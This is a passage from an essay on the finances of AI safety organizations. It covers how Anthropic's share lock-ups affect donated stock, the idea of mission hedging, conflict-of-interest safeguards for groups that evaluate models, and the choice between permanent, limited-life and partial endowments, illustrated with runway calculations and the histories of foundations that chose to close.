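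### Lock-ups

Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing, until about mid-May 2027, before they can sell all their shares. The wait is up to 365 days for the co-founders and anyone who owns more than 0.5 percent of the company, which includes Tallinn if Forbes's estimate is right. Shareholders can sell about 3.6 billion shares sooner, and employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day. The founders also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares brought them about $1.9 billion, so they have had some cash to give from the start.

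Many employees can't give away the bulk of their shares before spring either, so charities have to wait too. Lock-up agreements that allow gifts usually require the recipient to accept the same limits on selling. The price could fall sharply in the meantime. Truist, an American bank, studied 32 of the largest stock market listings and found that more than half fell by at least 50 percent at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). A group that expects $10 million of shares could end up with $5 million, so it shouldn't hire permanent staff until it has received and sold the shares.

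### The case for keeping the shares

The best argument for holding AI shares is mission hedging, which means investing in assets that gain value when the problem a charity works on gets worse. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran made the general case in 2017. A charity that fights climate change might own oil stocks so that it has more money if oil use grows. Similarly, a safety group might own AI shares, which should rise if AI advances quickly, leaving less time to make it safe.

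Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and a dollar of safety work does twice as much good if it is fast. A diversified fund is worth $200 million in both cases. A fund of AI shares is worth $100 million after slow progress and $300 million after fast progress, so its average value is also $200 million.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Average good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good per dollar | 1 unit | 2 units | |
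| Diversified fund | $200 million | $200 million | 300 million units |
| Fund of AI shares | $100 million | $300 million | 350 million units |

If *W* is the size of the fund and *V* the good that each dollar does, then

*E[WV] = E[W] × E[V] + Cov(W, V)*

The covariance is positive if the fund tends to be large when money is most useful. In this example, it adds 50 million units of good. If a dollar instead did half a unit of good after fast progress, the fund of AI shares would do 125 million units of good on average, and the diversified fund would do 150 million.

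Mission hedging works only if money is more useful when AI advances quickly, and it may not be. If AI shares rise sharply, Anthropic's founders and staff, the OpenAI Foundation and Tallinn will have far more to give, and safety groups may have more money than they can use. If the shares crash, grants will probably become scarce. Since the field's donors are already so heavily invested in AI, a group that depends on them might do better with investments that hold their value in a crash.

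For the hedge to work, the shares also have to rise when AI advances. A single developer can lose to a competitor even as the technology improves, so a mix of AI developers and chipmakers would be a better hedge and would carry less of the extra risk of owning a single stock. The mix would also reduce the conflict of interest, because a report on one developer's model would affect only a small part of the fund.

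Timing is another problem. The group has to sell shares before it can spend the money, and that may be too late if AI advances very suddenly. The hedge could also fail after a serious accident, because governments might restrict AI and drive the shares down just as demand for safety research rose.

ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech* offers another reason to hold the shares, arguing that investors who care about social benefits can influence the company. But a safety group that owned ordinary Anthropic stock would have very little influence. The $120 million holding in the earlier example would be about 0.01 percent of Anthropic's outstanding shares. The founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the vote, and they keep that control even if they give away nearly all their shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial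 stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors.

If mission hedging is worthwhile, a large foundation is better suited to do it than a group that tests models. The foundation can hold the shares, sell some when AI advances quickly, and give the group a cash endowment that doesn't depend on the share price or on further approval.

### Safeguards

Selling the shares on receipt is the simplest and most effective safeguard. Once the group has sold, it loses nothing if the price falls. Its board also doesn't have to decide each year whether to keep the shares, a decision outsiders might read as a judgment on the company.

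Selling the shares gets harder if the group evaluates unreleased models. An evaluator may learn of a serious flaw in an upcoming model before investors do, and selling a listed company's shares while holding important secret information can be illegal insider trading. The group could agree to a written schedule of sales before it learns anything confidential, or hand the shares to an independent custodian with orders to sell them as soon as possible. The custodian alone should decide when to sell, so that nobody can accuse the group of selling just before it publishes a critical report.

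A blind trust, in which a trustee manages investments without telling the owner what they are, would help only partly. If the group puts $120 million of one company's shares into the trust, it knows what the trust contains until the trustee sells them. The trustee would need an instruction to diversify, and the group would need to know when the trustee had finished.

Recusal can work when a director owns shares, but not when the organization does, because then the whole board has the same conflict. At the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn could recuse himself from a decision about a report on Anthropic, leaving four directors to make it. But the institute campaigns about AI companies in general, so a strict recusal rule would exclude him from much of its work. The institute instead applies its ordinary conflict-of-interest policy to him.

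Disclosing the shares takes almost no effort and lets readers judge the conflict of interest for themselves, but it doesn't remove the incentive to favor the company. A useful statement would give the value of the shares, the percentage of the fund they make up and the planned date of sale, and would appear in each report about the company.

Anthropic's own trust has one of the clearest rules on financial interests. According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no equity in the company, don't share in its profits, and are paid only for their time and service. Apollo Research applies a form of recusal to staff with a financial interest in a company it evaluates. METR bans gifts from AI-company employees, including gifts made at their direction, so the ban would also cover most grants that an Anthropic employee recommends through a donor-advised fund. It doesn't cover Tallinn, who is an investor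 rather than an employee. A foundation that an Anthropic founder had endowed but no longer directed would be a borderline case.

Organizations that refuse this money now give up much more than they used to. When METR adopted its policy, it was turning down gifts from well-paid engineers, some of whom could now endow the whole organization. Refusal may still be worthwhile for a group that evaluates Anthropic's models, because readers who distrust its findings can't easily check whether the money influenced them. Such a gift poses much less risk to a group that works on theory or biological threats, as long as the group receives the shares outright and sells them quickly.

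## Permanent, limited-life and partial endowments

People usually use "endowment" to mean money that nobody can reclaim and that will last forever. A safety group that has sold its donated shares, for example, owns cash that the donor can't take back but that may still run out. The group becomes independent of its donor as soon as nobody can reclaim the money, even if it plans to spend everything within ten years. A ten-year fund costs about a third as much as a permanent one, so the donor has to decide whether protecting the group after the tenth year is worth the extra cost.

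### How long a fund lasts

Call the value of the fund *V* and its yearly return after fees and inflation *r*. The charity spends *S* at the end of every year, adjusted for inflation. After *n* years the fund is worth

*V(1 + r)ⁿ − S × [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1] / r*

The runway is the number of years until this reaches zero:

*n = −ln(1 − rV/S) / ln(1 + r)*

If *S* is no more than *rV*, the fund never runs out. If the return is zero, the runway is *V/S*. The table shows the runway of a $10 million budget at three rates of return.

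| First year's spending as a share of the fund | Capital | Runway at 0% | Runway at 2% | Runway at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | 20 years | 26 years | 41 years |
| 10% | $100 million | 10 years | 11 years | 13 years |
| 20% | $50 million | 5 years | 5.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 25% | $40 million | 4 years | 4.2 years | 4.4 years |

Investment returns double the life of the largest fund but add less than six months to the smallest. A group that plans to spend its money within five years therefore has little reason to own stocks. If the market fell by 30 percent on the first day and then returned 4 percent a year, the $40 million fund would last 3 years instead of 4.4. The $200 million fund would last 21 years instead of 41, but its board would have much longer to respond.

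### The Future of Life Institute's runway

Vitalik Buterin can't take back his gift to the Future of Life Institute, but the money could run out within a few years. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025 and ended the year with $4.1 million available for the next year's expenses, so how long it can keep operating depends almost entirely on the Lightcone Foundation.

The table shows how long the money would last at a 4 percent return, starting from Lightcone's balance at the end of 2022, the rough estimate of what remained after its later grants, or the unlabeled figure on Kindora.

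| Lightcone's assets | All of the institute's 2025 spending | Its own work and running costs only |
|---|---|---|
| $57 million (estimate for the end of 2025) | 1.3 years | 3.2 years |
| $147.7 million (end of 2022) | 3.5 years | 9.2 years |
| $174.4 million (undated) | 4.2 years | 11.3 years |

The institute could more than double its runway by ending its grants to other charities. However, Lightcone also supports several other organizations, which shortens all these estimates. The Future of Life Foundation could add about six months of spending at the 2025 rate if it still had the $25 million it received in 2022.

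Lightcone has also given $20.75 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where it opened a donor-advised fund in 2022. That amount would cover more than five months of the institute's spending, but outsiders can't see how much remains in the fund or whether all the money went into it. The institute's 2022 grants to unnamed recipients, which total at least $175 million, are a larger unknown. If much of that money is in funds that the institute's directors advise, it could cover several more years of spending.

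### Founders who can't foresee what the money will be for

The French economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot made an early case against permanent funds in *Foundation* (1757), an article for Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. He argued that society's needs change while a foundation's purpose stays fixed. Leprosy had nearly disappeared, but Europe was still full of leper hospitals, partly because some people profited from keeping them open. Even a useful foundation would decline, because successors don't inherit the founder's enthusiasm and, with a guaranteed income, don't have to earn their pay. Turgot wrote that hospitals whose income lost value got rid of beds but kept paying their chaplains.

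Turgot preferred voluntary associations whose members contributed to a cause for as long as it needed help. If the managers misused the money, contributions would soon stop. He considered this renewal pressure an advantage. But he had in mind many citizens who could each see how the association spent the money, whereas one funder provides more than half of AI safety grants.

American trusts have had the same trouble with changing needs. A St. Louis fund from the mid-nineteenth century helped travelers on their way to settle the West. It had outlived its usefulness by 1900, but changing its purpose took seven court cases over more than thirty years, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*

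In an 1833 essay on corporation and church property, John Stuart Mill proposed a compromise in which the law would respect founders' wishes during their lives and for as long afterward as a prudent person could foresee. After that, the state could put the money to better use. *Perpetual Foundations* (2020), a blog post on the essay, points out that this would have taken money from living clergymen, not from the dead. It would also have strengthened the state against a church that opposed many of the reforms Mill's allies wanted. A government with the same power today could redirect the endowment of a safety group whose findings it disliked, so Mill's proposal could deprive the group of the independence that its endowment was supposed to provide.

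The philosopher Theodore Lechterman makes a narrower objection in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (2023). He argues that control by past donors is objectionable to the extent that they couldn't make sound judgments about distant conditions. This is a strong argument against a permanent fund for one safety technique, but a much weaker one against a permanent fund for AI safety research in general, because a donor to the general fund leaves nearly all the judgments to people alive when the money is spent.

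### Saving for a slump or for patient donors

Some political theorists think long-lasting funds are especially suited to work on catastrophes. Lechterman reports that Chiara Cordelli and Rob Reich argue that elected governments tend to neglect the distant future, and that private money should supplement public preparations for unlikely disasters. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* describes Reich's view that perpetuity gives foundations an advantage over ordinary democratic politics but may also threaten democratic ideals.

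Many AI safety donors own shares in AI companies, so a crash could reduce most of the field's grants at once. Companies short of money might also cut their own safety teams, making an outside watchdog more useful. The watchdog would need a permanent fund to survive a funding slump only if the slump lasted a very long time, and a three-year reserve costs about a ninth as much. A permanent fund has the advantage if slumps recur, because the watchdog would have to refill a reserve after each one.

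The economist Philip Trammell gives a different reason to save. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) models several funders who care about the same public good, such as safety research, but differ in how much they value the future. Less patient funders spend early. Because they already pay for the most useful current work, a patient funder invests its money and spends later, when the others have little left. In the simplest versions of the model, patient funders spend nothing early on and less patient ones spend nothing later.

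This could describe AI safety in 2026, when grants to the field were growing quickly. A patient donor might reasonably think that another $10 million would do more good in 2040. Trammell's result supports waiting to spend, but it doesn't support a permanent endowment, because a group that spends 4 percent a year starts spending too early for a very patient donor and never spends most of its capital.

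A patient donor also has to consider how its spending schedule changes those of other funders, as Trammell notes in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020). If other funders expect an endowed group to cover its own costs, they may give their money to other groups. The endowment would then replace their grants instead of adding to them.

### How the expected arrival of advanced AI changes the choice

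Waiting to spend an endowment is a mistake if the money will be much less useful after advanced AI arrives. Safety researchers may have only a few years to influence how developers build the first very capable systems. If they fail, there may be no people alive to spend the money, and even if they succeed, AI systems may do much of the research that the endowment was meant to fund.

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ widely. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical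 occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to give the earlier date more weight.

The next table compares four plans for a $250 million fund that starts at the end of 2026 and earns 4 percent after fees and inflation. All amounts are in 2026 prices.

| Plan | Yearly budget, 2027–2032 | Yearly budget, 2033–2050 | Left at the end of 2050 |
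|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | $10 million | $10 million | $250 million |
| Spend everything by 2032 | $47.7 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Spend everything by 2050 | $16.4 million | $16.4 million | Nothing |
| Spend half by each date | $32 million | $8.2 million | Nothing |

If advanced AI arrives in 2032 and makes money useless for safety, the permanent fund will have spent $60 million on the problem and left $250 million unused. The group will have had almost four-fifths less to spend than it could have had. If the date is 2050, a permanent fund reduces the budget by about two-fifths, while the fund that closed in 2032 will have paid for nothing in the last 18 years. Splitting the money between a permanent and a limited-life fund reduces the damage from a wrong forecast, but it also cuts the budget by three-quarters in 2032, so much of the early money should go to temporary projects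 rather than permanent staff.

These figures assume that a group can spend $47.7 million a year about as well as $10 million. If it can't find enough good researchers or run additional useful experiments, the case for spending quickly is weaker. A watchdog may also still be needed after 2032, since somebody will have to check the systems developers have built.

More elaborate models also give different answers. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that AI safety funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and up to 35 percent in some cases. In most cases, the best schedule did 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the interest, a modest gain given how much the schedules can differ. In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate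 never exceeded 5 percent a year, even with an early date for advanced AI, though the author said the model wasn't correct.

Both models describe funders as a group, so neither gives the right payout for a single organization. They also need assumptions about how quickly safety work gets more expensive or less useful, which nobody has measured well. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* makes the general argument for giving later but concedes that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

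A board with unrestricted money can revise its closing date as forecasts change. A board with a true endowment would need the donor's consent or a court order to spend much faster, and either might come too late.

### Foundations that chose to close

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought perpetual trusts were wasteful and often harmful. He required his foundation, the Rosenwald Fund, to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. The fund helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South. Its capital was mostly Sears stock, and it had to cut back when the stock lost most of its value in the Depression.

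Rosenwald died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before its deadline. Despite having a closing date, it kept making new grants until the end, including a 1948 fellowship for the writer James Baldwin. But when it closed, many schools for Black children still needed help that it could no longer provide.

Atlantic Philanthropies, founded by Chuck Feeney, took longer to wind up. Its board decided in 2002 to spend everything, and the foundation made its last grants in 2016. A shrinking staff oversaw the remaining grants until it closed in 2020, having given away more than $8 billion. Some of its last big grants paid for fellowship programs meant to continue long after it closed. A closing foundation can thus give its grantees a form of independence that annual grants don't, because it pays them in advance and won't be there to judge a renewal.

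Under an earlier rule cited by Lechterman, the Gates Foundation would close 50 years after the last death among Bill Gates, Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would instead close at the end of 2045, after spending about $200 billion over twenty years. That averages $10 billion a year, compared to about $4 billion a year in its first 25 years. Gates argued that the problems it works on are too urgent to keep the money for later. The foundation's final years can't be studied yet, and the board could still change the closing date.

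All three are grantmakers, which can reduce their giving without laying off many people. A research group with a closing date would have to persuade its researchers to stay until the end. If its payroll is $5 million a year, a 20 percent bonus for staying through the last two years would cost $2 million. The group should also set aside money for archiving its data and answering questions about its last reports.

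A limited-life group's last year could be a good time to publish unwelcome findings, because a group that is really closing has no grant to renew. But its researchers will be looking for jobs, perhaps at the companies they have been studying. If the directors secretly hope that a funder will rescue the group, the pressure to please funders will return well before the money runs out.

The end date of a limited-life endowment is also arbitrary, an objection Philanthropy Roundtable raises in its introduction to the debate. Most charities have no basis in their work for choosing 20 years over 70. AI safety organizations can at least use forecasts, though these differ by decades.

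### Endowing the core and raising the rest

A donor can also make part of the budget permanent. In a partial endowment of this kind, the capital pays for a core staff and for publishing their work, while larger projects have to win grants. For an organization that spends $10 million a year, the core might cost $4 million:

| Core cost | Per year | Permanent capital at a 4% payout | Capital for ten years |
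|---|---|---|---|
| Ten senior staff | $2.5 million | $62.5 million | $20 million |
| Publication and legal review | $0.5 million | $12.5 million | $4 million |
| Management, accounts and office | $1 million | $25 million | $8 million |
| Total | $4 million | $100 million | $32 million |

With $100 million, a donor could therefore pay for the core permanently or for the whole organization for 13 years. A donor who expects advanced AI in the early 2030s should usually prefer to fund the whole organization, because its expensive experiments can then start without waiting for other funders. Funding the core permanently is more attractive to a donor who expects advanced AI later, or who thinks other funders will readily pay for projects.

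The endowed core protects the group from closure. If a funder that provides 80 percent of the $6 million the group raises for projects leaves over a critical report, the group loses $4.8 million but keeps its senior researchers. They can finish and publish the report, then look for another funder for the next one.

The group would still have to convince outside funders that a project was worth doing, which partly answers Turgot's worry about people with a guaranteed income. But it could publish the results without anyone's permission, provided its grant agreements didn't give funders the right to approve them.

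Funders would still influence what the group studies. If they pay for work on one safety technique and not another, senior staff will be tempted to propose projects on the funded one. The core budget could cover a skeptical paper that needs only reading and argument, but one that needs $2 million of computing power would require a willing funder. The group might also take money from a difficult donor to grow, as Brookings did from Qatar. It could limit its dependence on such donors by not using project money to hire permanent staff. Evaluators would still depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and staff would still depend on the board.

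The core is mostly salaries, so rising pay seriously threatens it. If core costs grew by 5 percent a year, the $4 million core would need $267 million of capital, more than the whole organization needed on the original assumptions. A $100 million endowment could pay all ten senior staff at first, but project grants would have to cover a growing part of their salaries, and those staff would again need a funder's approval to keep their jobs.
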